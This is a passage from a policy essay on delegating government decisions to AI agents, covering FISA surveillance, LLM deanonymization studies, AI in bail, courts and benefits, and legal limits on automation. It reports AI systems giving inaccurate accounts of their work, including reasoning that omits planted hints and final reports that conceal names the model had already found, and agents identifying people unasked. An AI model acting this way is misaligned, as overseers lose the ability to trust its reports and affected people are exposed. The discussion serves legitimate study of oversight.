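The FBI's searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to an official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The recent figures may be badly incomplete. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal advocacy group, reports that Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool for searching Section 702 data. Staff who used it to look for Americans did not record their reasons or get approval, and nobody counted or audited the searches.

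The department told the court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025. In March 2026 the court reportedly found that the FBI was using a similar one. The opinion is still classified, so this account relies on press reports. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) also cites an anonymous source who said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies.

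An AI agent could create the same gap without anyone building a special tool. The rules on searching assume that somebody types in a name or an email address, which leaves a record. Language models search by meaning instead. As Just Security explains, a model told to find a protest's organiser can pick out a woman whose messages never use the word "protest", even though no one has entered her name. It is unclear whether that counts as a search for her, and the approval rules depend on the answer.

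The limits on keeping records have a similar weakness. Agencies are generally supposed to delete information about Americans after five years, but a senior official can extend the period by stating in writing that the information serves an authorised intelligence need. Just Security warns that a model could draft these justifications in enormous numbers. The official would still have to sign them, but signing would be a much weaker check if thousands arrived every week.

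Section 702 also covers only part of what the agencies collect. Executive Order 12333 governs much of their collection overseas and allows them to gather communications in bulk, without naming a target. No court supervises this collection. Just Security gives the example of SOMALGET, a programme under which the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Even when such programmes capture Americans' messages, the American government does not regard them as mass domestic surveillance, because they do not target Americans. Such definitions also matter to AI companies, since mass surveillance of Americans was one of the uses in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

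Agencies can avoid many of these rules by buying data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that investigators generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar information, gathered from phone apps, to anyone who pays. Testifying to Congress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Matthew Guariglia said that AI makes these purchases more revealing (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, 2026). For example, a model could infer that a man belongs to a particular mosque from his visits to its website, his reactions to its social media posts and his phone's location during services. In 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would have stopped the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect, but the bill has not become law.

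### What it now costs to identify someone

Guariglia argues that many protections against surveillance used to depend on how much work it took to track even one person. Most people were safe from close attention because no agency had enough staff for it. Several studies from 2026 suggest that language models have removed much of this protection.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the person behind an online account. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and usually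 gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

A skilled investigator could have used the same clues. Lermen and colleagues say the change is in the cost. At the price they paid, running the agent on 50 million people would cost between 50 and 200 million dollars, which many governments could afford. If an investigator needed two hours for each person, the same job would occupy 50,000 investigators for a year.

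The 67% is probably too high for most anonymous accounts, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying hard to hide. Matching also gets harder as the number of accounts grows. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues started from LinkedIn profiles and had language models find the matching Hacker News accounts. With one wrong match in ten allowed, the models found 68% of the people among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. The researchers project about 27% for 100 million accounts, an extrapolation far beyond what they tested.

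Everyone in that test had a matching account, but an agency may search for people who are not in its data. It would then face the same problem as with the threshold, because when real matches are rare, most of the matches a system proposes can be wrong. A cheap search may therefore attribute a stranger's words to someone who, under secret surveillance, would have no chance to point out the mistake.

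Identification can also happen when nobody asks for it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of records that shared a few details, one with names and one without. Even when the task was innocent analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the anonymous person in 16 of 20 cases. This shows that an agent can learn who someone is without any instruction that an auditor would recognise as a request to identify them, though the tests were small and constructed, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

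This matters for the American practice of masking, in which an intelligence report replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". Someone who wants the name must ask for it and show a need to know. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested a comparable protection on invented interviews based on public information about real people. It masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews where models had previously identified the person. At least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of them. Intelligence reports may contain fewer clues than a long interview, but an agency can compare them with far more than the public web.

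Wen and Li also told the models to protect privacy, which greatly reduced how often the models gave the right name. But in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search. An agency that checked only the agent's final reports would think the masking had worked.

### Would an agent protect people better than analysts do?

One serious argument for using an agent is that it can search private messages without a person reading them. Suppose the agent examines all 54,495 people flagged at the stricter setting and sends the 2,000 strongest cases to analysts. More than 52,000 people would then not have their messages read by an analyst. Without the agent, analysts might have had to open every file. If the main harm of surveillance is that other people see your private life, this is a large improvement.

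An agent can also keep a complete record of every search it runs, including the reason for it and the threshold it used. Human analysts apply thresholds too, but partly out of habit, which a court can't inspect. With an agent, officials could try several thresholds on old data, see how many people each one would flag, and ask the court to approve a specific one.

Applying the rules uniformly would also be valuable, because people have often broken the current ones. The Brennan Center lists baseless FBI searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An agent that reliably followed the rules would refuse all of those searches, no matter who asked, and would delete each record on the required date.

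Supporters can add that missing a real threat has serious consequences. More than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702 information, according to a government figure that Michigan Public (2026) reports. That figure measures how heavily officials use the information, not how many attacks it has prevented.

All these benefits depend on how people configure the agent and on whether anyone outside the agency can check. The FBI's filtering tools were also software and could presumably have logged every search about an American, so good logging needs an agency that wants it or an overseer that can require it. Given the results from Wen and Li, the log must cover everything the agent retrieved as well as what it reported. The absence of a human reader also does little to help someone whom border guards detain because of the agent's conclusion.

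Secrecy makes outside checks difficult. The court's March 2026 opinion on filtering tools was still secret in early December, although a 2024 law set a 180-day deadline for reviewing whether to release such opinions. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the government is breaking the law by withholding it. If Congress and the public can't learn how ordinary search tools broke the rules, they are unlikely to learn how an AI agent did.

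In most of government, the people affected find many of the mistakes. A woman who wrongly loses her housing benefit will notice and complain, even if nobody audits her file. Someone under secret surveillance usually doesn't know there is anything to complain about. In 2025 the US government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information. The number would be small in any case, because most targets are foreigners abroad whom the United States will never prosecute. People in some countries can ask for a review of how American agencies have handled their data, but a person who suspects nothing has little reason to ask. An agent could wrongly watch thousands of people for years without being corrected by any of them, and the agency might take the lack of complaints as evidence that the system worked.

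An agent would also make surveillance easier to expand. The number of section 702 targets grew by about a fifth in 2025, and the court approved a new category of intelligence that year, on the drugs trade. Growth eventually requires more staff and a larger budget when humans do the analysis, which gives legislators an occasion to ask questions, whereas a manager can lower an agent's threshold or add a step to its contact search in a few seconds. Just Security notes that concern about the volume of Americans' data helped to end two earlier NSA programmes. But Congress has let the NSA avoid estimating how many Americans' communications it collects under section 702, so even a very large increase might go unnoticed.

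The case for an agent is therefore much stronger when people have set the threshold, the number of steps and the period for keeping records, and a court can check the agent's logs against those limits. An order to miss as few people as possible sets none of these limits, so it lets the agent choose the scope of surveillance in a field where outsiders are least able to see what it chose.

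## The case for delegating where machines decide better

Surveillance is hard to automate safely because hardly anyone can check the results. Benefits offices and courts are easier to study, and researchers have found a great deal of human error there. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from the United States. As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a ruling on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7% died while waiting. Estimates of the error rate in federal workers' compensation range from 20% to 40%, and 44% of food aid denials are incorrect. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90% to 52%.

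People who favour automation cite figures like these and say critics compare AI with a careful, impartial official who has plenty of time, when the real alternative is an overworked one. A family wrongly refused food aid goes hungry whoever made the mistake, so if a machine would make fewer mistakes, keeping the official does harm too. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, add that many errors and biases in government come from how people think, alone and in groups.

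### "Regulating by robot"

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made an influential version of this argument in their article "Regulating by Robot", which they summarise in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017). They expected machine learning to decide benefit claims and licence applications faster and more accurately than officials, and perhaps with less bias.

They also argued that American law already allows this. To judge whether a procedure is fair, courts weigh how often it goes wrong, what the person stands to lose and what the procedure costs the government. The person's stake is the same whoever decides, so a machine that makes fewer errors at lower cost should pass the test more easily than an official.

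Another legal doctrine requires Congress to give an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power. Coglianese and Lehr thought machine learning would easily satisfy this, because officials have to give an algorithm a precise mathematical goal before it can learn. That was a good argument about the algorithms of 2017, but it doesn't apply to AI agents. Officials can give an agent an order as vague as "clear the backlog", and so hand over a decision without settling the goal.

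Later work is more ambitious, with Coglianese (2021) arguing in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than the present system does. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests that people may eventually be better able to understand why an AI system acted than why an official did. Neither argues for unlimited delegation. Caputo wants it confined to specific purposes and would consider putting some decisions off limits.

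### Bail in New York

For years the best evidence for delegating decisions to machines came from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York the judge is supposed to consider the risk that the defendant won't come back to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict that risk from facts such as the current charge and criminal record.

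In simulations, following the algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

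An algorithm's release decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. A judge may have jailed a man for something that isn't in the data, such as his behavior in the courtroom. If so, he may be a worse risk than a released man with an identical record, and an algorithm that would free him would perform worse in practice than the data suggest.

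Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round this. Courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe. They then used the algorithm to pick the riskiest of them for jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. The remaining defendants missed court less often than those the stricter judge had released.

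This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved if released, because the algorithm only jails people the judges released. For the same reason, it can't show that the algorithm would be right to release someone the judges jailed. The two headline figures involve such releases, so they rest partly on an assumption. The comparison is still impressive evidence that judges rank this particular risk badly, but it is weaker evidence that an algorithm should decide bail, since a judge may also care whether jail would make someone lose a job.

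### Language models in the judge's seat

The bail algorithm only produced a score, whereas language models can read the arguments in a case and write an opinion. In *Judge AI*, first circulated in 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case concerned a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. Across versions of the case, an earlier ruling either supported or undermined the conviction, and the commander was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. The original researchers treated his attitude as legally irrelevant.

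When the earlier ruling supported the conviction and the commander was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. Across all versions of the case, the model followed the earlier ruling and ignored the commander's attitude, which did influence the judges. Law students who took the same test decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran point out that this similarity is not entirely to the model's credit, since few people would want students as judges.

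Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. An injured passenger's pain and lost enjoyment of life were valued at $750,000. Kansas capped such awards at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. Under the original experimenters' definition, the right answer depended on which state's court was hearing the case and where the accident happened.

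| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs, and newer models have since replaced it. The judges had 50 minutes and worked without the clerks and colleagues they would normally consult, so 52% probably understates how well they do in court. The choice of model also matters, because an agency that bought the wrong one would have done no better than the judges.

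A real court also has lawyers trying to win. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of legal arguments could significantly influence every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. Good arguments ought to influence a judge, but a weak case might win because one side could afford to present it better, which also happens with human judges.

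### A trial in a benefits office

These experiments tested machines in place of officials, but Magesh and colleagues tested one that assisted officials, in a randomised trial with the US Department of Labor and the Colorado agency that pays unemployment benefit. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends one or both written follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, but it never decided who was eligible. The trial didn't measure whether final decisions became more accurate.

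The agency chose eight relatively experienced adjudicators to take part. They worked on 200 real past claims in which the worker had quit, using the tool one week and working without it the next. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts in all. Six people from the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the agency had originally sent, or a draft no person had edited.

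The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be chance. It made easy claims slightly quicker, but on harder ones the adjudicators used the time they saved to edit. The average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3, and the reviewers didn't think the questionnaires were better.

| Drafts compared | What the reviewers preferred |
|---|---|
| Adjudicators with the tool against adjudicators without it | No clear difference |
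| Adjudicators with the tool against the tool alone | Adjudicators with the tool |
| The tool alone against the original questions | The tool in 54% of comparisons, the original in 31% |
| Adjudicators without the tool against the original questions | The adjudicators in 56%, the original in 26% |

If the researchers had compared the tool only with the agency's old files, they would have reported a success, although with just 90 comparisons, a gap of that size could be luck. But adjudicators in the control group, who worked without the tool, beat the old files by at least as much, perhaps because they were unusually good, had no backlog or took more care during a study. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, which suggests that agencies shouldn't rely on users' opinions of a product.

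The tool may have reduced differences between adjudicators. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated these two adjudicators' drafts well below their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. A claimant's chances shouldn't depend on which adjudicator handles the case, so this would be a benefit if the result held up. But the result is based on two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers.

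Privacy rules kept the claims data on the agency's own systems, so the researchers used Llama-3 8B, a small open model far weaker than today's best. A better model might have done more. The trial also makes it harder to argue that the existing official is the right comparison, because much of the improvement seems to have come from giving good officials favourable conditions. Defenders of that comparison can fairly answer that no agency can give every claim that much attention. Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to help most during a surge, when agencies hire many inexperienced staff.

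### Judgement under uncertainty

Many official decisions rest on a forecast, such as whether a company will keep to the terms of its licence. AI has improved quickly at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals scored 0.26 points per question more than the bots, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the organisation that runs that forecasting test, reaches a similar conclusion about people with outstanding forecasting records.

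The choice of system still matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. These contests also use questions that have a clear answer within months, so they are a better guide to how well machines predict whether a firm will go bankrupt than to how well they decide whether a parent is fit to keep a child.

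An official also needs to know when to say "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In a benefits office, a guess could lead to a refusal letter, so an agency should test for guessing separately from accuracy.

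### Does greater accuracy mean the machine should decide?

If a model makes fewer mistakes than officials, it is hard to object on grounds of accuracy to letting it decide many routine questions, such as whether a claimant earned enough last year to qualify. Whether a machine may hold public power at all is a separate question. But even on accuracy alone, the case for letting the model decide is doubtful in several kinds of case.

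The case for delegating is weaker when people dispute the right answer. In some versions of the car accident case, the judge had a clear rule to apply. In others, the judge had to apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took that phrase to mean the state where both people lived. Posner and Saran doubt that it allows only one answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate judgement. Judges also applied the cap less often than the law required, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman.

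That explanation is only partial. When the clear rule required the cap and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges applied it. Each version had only seven or eight judges on average, but it is difficult to call the decision not to apply the cap a reasonable reading of the rule. Whether those judges failed or acted justly depends on what people want from judges.

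Using a model doesn't remove such disputes. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five models on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A ministry that chose between these models on price would also be taking a side in an old legal argument, probably without knowing it.

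Defenders reply that officials disagree just as much and that their disagreements are harder to see. With an algorithm, the government can choose a position once and publish it. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2018) argue that an agency can satisfy the law and the public by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. This is a good reply when someone with authority has made the choice, but it doesn't help much with close cases that the published position doesn't settle. Posner said of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," in a lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

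Accuracy also means little when nobody learns the outcome. A child-welfare office that removes a child never finds out whether the child would have been safe at home. A model trained on past removals may copy the office's habits, and its agreement with those habits will look like accuracy. Defenders can answer that officials get no better feedback and have no better claim to be right. They can also point to the bail study, which used differences between judges to recover part of the missing information. But that method requires several decision-makers who disagree. If one model handled every case the same way, researchers would have no lenient judges to learn from unless the agency deliberately varied some decisions.

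An automated system can also repeat one error in every office. Magesh and colleagues note that a system Michigan introduced in 2013 falsely accused more than 20,000 people of benefit fraud. One careless investigator could not have accused so many. Errors of this kind can also survive an appeal. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims, a model wrongly refuses 5%, and everyone wrongly refused appeals.

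| First decision | Appeal | Valid claims still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Official | A different official | 1% |
| Model | The same model | Up to 5% |
| Model | Official | 0.5% |

The first and last rows assume that the two decision-makers err independently. Officials in the same agency share training and guidance, so the true figure in the first row would be higher than 1%. Even so, the less accurate officials could easily end up with fewer wrong refusals than a model that also decides appeals against its own refusals.

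Defenders answer that a shared error is also easier to repair. Caputo argues that once someone has identified a problem in an algorithm, it may be possible to correct it in a way that might not work with people. Changing one program is quicker than retraining thousands of officials, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and a consistent error can be mistaken for intended policy. Letting the model decide first and having people hear the appeals, as in the last row of the table, may be a better answer. It gives the lowest error rate of the three, provided that wrongly refused claimants appeal and that the officials hearing them form their own view rather than simply trusting the machine.

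## The case for delegating within legal limits

Some people accept that a model may handle routine cases better than officials do, but want the law to set the terms on which it decides. They point out that governments already delegate decisions to bodies they can't fully understand. Few members of the US Congress could check the statistics in a drug trial, so Congress leaves that to the Food and Drug Administration. Administrative law makes this tolerable by limiting what agencies may decide and how they decide it.

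In a 2025 paper, Caputo compares AI agents to government agencies. Agencies know more than the legislators and judges who supervise them, and they can drift from their purpose, for instance when a regulator starts serving the industry it oversees. AI agents pose both problems too. Caputo writes about AI that helps govern other AI, so applying the argument to benefits or surveillance extends it beyond the paper.

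### Five rules for agencies, applied to an AI agent

Since 1928, the Supreme Court has required Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power. An AI agent would need such a principle from someone entitled to give it. In a benefits office, that person would have to state what the benefit is for, how much delay is acceptable for the sake of accuracy, and which choices the agent may not make. An instruction to "clear the backlog" would be inadequate because it covers none of these.

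But American courts have applied this test leniently. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lack of an intelligible principle in only two cases, both in 1935, and it has accepted guidance as loose as regulating "in the public interest". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes that the Court recently declined to revive a stricter version. Vague guidance does less damage when the trained officials who interpret it are subject to many other checks. An AI agent would need a much stricter version of the test than courts have applied to agencies.

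On questions of great public importance, courts expect Congress to grant an agency power explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use a general clause in an old statute to shift electricity generation away from coal. An equivalent rule for AI agents would bar them from acting on such questions without explicit authorization. A security service's agent couldn't treat an order to find foreign helpers as permission to score all 50 million adults in the country. It would have to ask first.

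A rule like that catches one big step more easily than many small ones. An agent that lowers its threshold for suspicion slightly each week never makes a decision that looks major, yet after a year it might be watching ten times as many people. Its limits should therefore cap the total effect of its decisions as well as the effect of each one.

Under the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decisions of the 1940s, courts also judge an agency's action on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and government lawyers can't defend it later with better ones. This rule matters even more with language models, because a ministry could use one to produce a persuasive defence of any decision with almost no effort. The agent would have to record its reasons before it stops a payment, somewhere that neither it nor the agency can edit afterwards.

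A record that satisfies a judge may not help the claimant understand the decision. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people see even accurate decisions as arbitrary when they aren't given reasons they can understand, and recommends short letters in plain language explaining decisions with serious consequences.

Under "hard look" review, judges check whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and the obvious alternatives. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. It did so because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, which the judges could see without knowing which device was safest.

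A court could review an AI agent's decisions in the same way. In the case of the woman on housing benefit whose wages were late, a judge could cancel the suspension if the log showed that the agent never opened her payslip. The judge would not have to decide whether late wages are exceptional. The log would have to record which documents the agent read, which alternatives it considered, such as writing to her first, and why it rejected them.

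Caputo's last parallel is public participation. Before issuing a rule, an American agency usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the serious ones. An AI agent that decides for itself how to treat late wages has in effect made a rule without these steps. Abiri relays a warning from the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron about "rulemaking by model iteration rather than public comment". The agency could publish the agent's working policies in advance. A trade union might then point out that care workers often receive back pay in the autumn, which the agency may not have known. Participation also applies to individual cases, so the woman should get a chance to explain the money before she loses her benefit.

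### Which decisions the law might hand over

These rules suit some decisions better than others. Caputo's 2026 article sorts government decisions into three groups and gives AI a different role in each.

| Decisions | Examples | What AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine rulings on individual cases | Benefits, licences, permits | Match facts to legal criteria, flag unusual cases and explain the result |
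| Technical rules | Air quality standards, drug approvals | Process the evidence and make it easier to check, without replacing expert judgement |
| Contested choices between values | Privacy against security in surveillance | Show what is at stake and who gains or loses, so that people can choose |

Caputo sees the most serious risk in the value choices, and uses the term "values laundering" for cases where officials hide a political choice behind the apparent neutrality of software. With the security service's threshold, for example, if a minister reports only that "the system identified 500,000 persons of interest", the public may not realise that anyone chose how many innocent people to flag for each extra spy found, and the minister can blame the system if things go badly.

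Caputo's remedy is to make agencies write such choices into the official record, including how much weight the system gives each factor and which error rates the agency accepts. This works for settings that someone in the agency chose, but less well for preferences a model picked up in training, because the agency may not know they exist.

Decisions are also harder to sort than the table makes them look. Housing benefit is a routine matter, but deciding whether late wages are "exceptional" partly means choosing between protecting public money and protecting tenants. The permit agent faced the same kind of choice when it had to either refuse incomplete applications or wait for the missing documents.

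German law draws a comparable line. Since 2017, a general rule has let authorities issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the case leaves no discretion or room for judgement. A looser rule for welfare authorities lets a machine decide unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Under either rule, someone has to notice that a case isn't routine, and an agency that relies on an AI agent will probably leave that to the agent.

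Dividing the questions within a case between the agent and officials would be safer than dividing whole categories of benefit between them. The agent could add up the woman's income and check the dates on her payslip. Officials would decide once, publicly, how to treat late wages, and the agent would apply their answer.

### How well the comparison holds up

The comparison relies on a legal arrangement that the US Supreme Court has been dismantling. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. In June 2026 it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect the heads of independent expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo interprets these rulings as an attempt to move power to people and institutions that the public can understand and hold responsible. Judges with that aim may be reluctant to accept decisions from a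 system that only specialists can examine.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an agency that files this text as the reasons for its decision might not be giving the true ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that such text often omits what drove the answer. In one experiment, researchers inserted a suggested answer into the question. The models usually adopted it and argued for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

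Case files contain many hints that could sway an agent's decision. If an earlier caseworker had written "probably fraud" in the woman's file, an agent might stop her benefit because of that note but cite her income in its explanation. A judge who read only the explanation would find nothing wrong with it.

Those two models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues mention a warning that tests with planted hints can exaggerate the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that reasoning models give more faithful accounts than other models, though their accounts are still far from perfect. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that found a model can appear faithful while leaving out key factors. An agency therefore can't assume that a model's account of its reasoning is false, or rely on it as it would on a sworn statement.

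Defenders of delegation reply that officials are no better at explaining their decisions. Psychologists showed in the 1970s that people often misreport what influenced their judgements, and Caputo points out that an examiner who refuses a disability claim may not know her own reasons. An AI agent at least allows some checks that are impossible with an examiner. The agency can log every document the agent opens. If the agent refuses a claim and the file contains a note about fraud, the agency can also run the case again without the note. If the agent then grants the claim, the note probably influenced the refusal, whatever written reasons the agent gave.

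Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might eventually allow even closer checks. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining memorised patterns with calculation. When asked for its method, however, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school. Caputo hopes that auditors will one day detect pretexts by comparing a model's explanation with its internal workings, but accepts that current techniques give only limited insight into large models.

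Rerunning cases is more practical today, provided the agency has prepared for it. The agency must keep the exact version of the model, the instructions and the data used in the original decision. It must also repeat each test many times, because a model can give different answers to the same file. If it rents the model and the company withdraws it, the agency can no longer rerun the cases. The defenders' reply is therefore strong only for agencies that buy and run their systems with later review in mind.

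Speed is a harder problem because a judge sees a case only after someone has lost a benefit, complained and reached the court. Suppose an agent suspends 500 benefits each working day, 5% of them by mistake. If the first court ruling takes a year, the agent will by then have suspended about 125,000 benefits, including about 6,250 by mistake. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe legal answers about AI agents as slow, retrospective and disconnected from the systems that caused the dispute. They propose tying each agent to an identified legal person and having software check the applicable law before every act. They have not yet tested this in practice.

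A late ruling is also awkward to carry out. If a court cancels everything the agent decided, it puts many correct decisions in doubt and may overwhelm the agency. Caputo would often prefer an order that fixes the specific fault, but would still consider cancelling the decisions if the agent had systematically refused eligible people.

Caputo's main answer is that courts should examine the system as well as the single decision. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording the system's purpose, data, known failures and error rates for different groups, along with every change made to it and the official responsible for it. A change that significantly altered the results, such as a supplier's update that made the agent stricter about late wages overnight, would require public notice. If independent auditors had confirmed that the agency met set standards, judges would presume that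 the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit".

The approach suits mass decisions, but it could fail people with unusual circumstances. If claimants with late wages make up 3% of the caseload, an agent could misjudge every one of them and still score 97% in an audit. Caputo requires separate results for different groups, but that helps only if someone has counted these claimants as a group. A woman who has just lost her benefit would then have to find the flaw in the dossier and overcome a presumption in the agency's favour. Caputo also concedes that the scheme fails if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the systems' complexity.

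### Limits already in law

Some countries limited automated decisions long before AI agents existed. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need the last exception.

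An agency can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, cites EU guidelines under which human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank decided on the loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, an AI system that officially only recommends stopping benefits could count as making the decision if officials nearly always follow its recommendations.

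The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Member states resisted, and a compromise text from April 2026, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the ban with limited exceptions. Member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that final negotiations had to wait for the European Parliament, so the original Article 22 still applies.

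The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. A trained person must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, but doesn't have to approve every decision. This duty isn't yet in force. An omnibus law postponed it from August 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

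The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make solely automated decisions, with stricter rules when they use sensitive information such as health data. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

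British law still treats a decision differently depending on whether a person was meaningfully involved in it. The DUA Act doesn't define "meaningful", although a minister may do so later, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued draft guidance in March. Two months later, an ICO impact assessment (2026) cited evidence that organisations were applying the idea inconsistently.

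Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in June 2025, bases its rules on how much harm a decision could do. Departments must complete and publish an impact assessment that places each system on one of four levels. Systems on the two lower levels, where effects are limited and likely to be reversible, may decide without direct human involvement. On the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires explanations and a way to challenge decisions, but it binds only federal departments.

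In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its 2024 memo on government AI with a new one, M-25-21. The office now tells agencies to adopt AI faster but still requires minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, where AI serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review for people who want to appeal. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, 445 of them high-impact.

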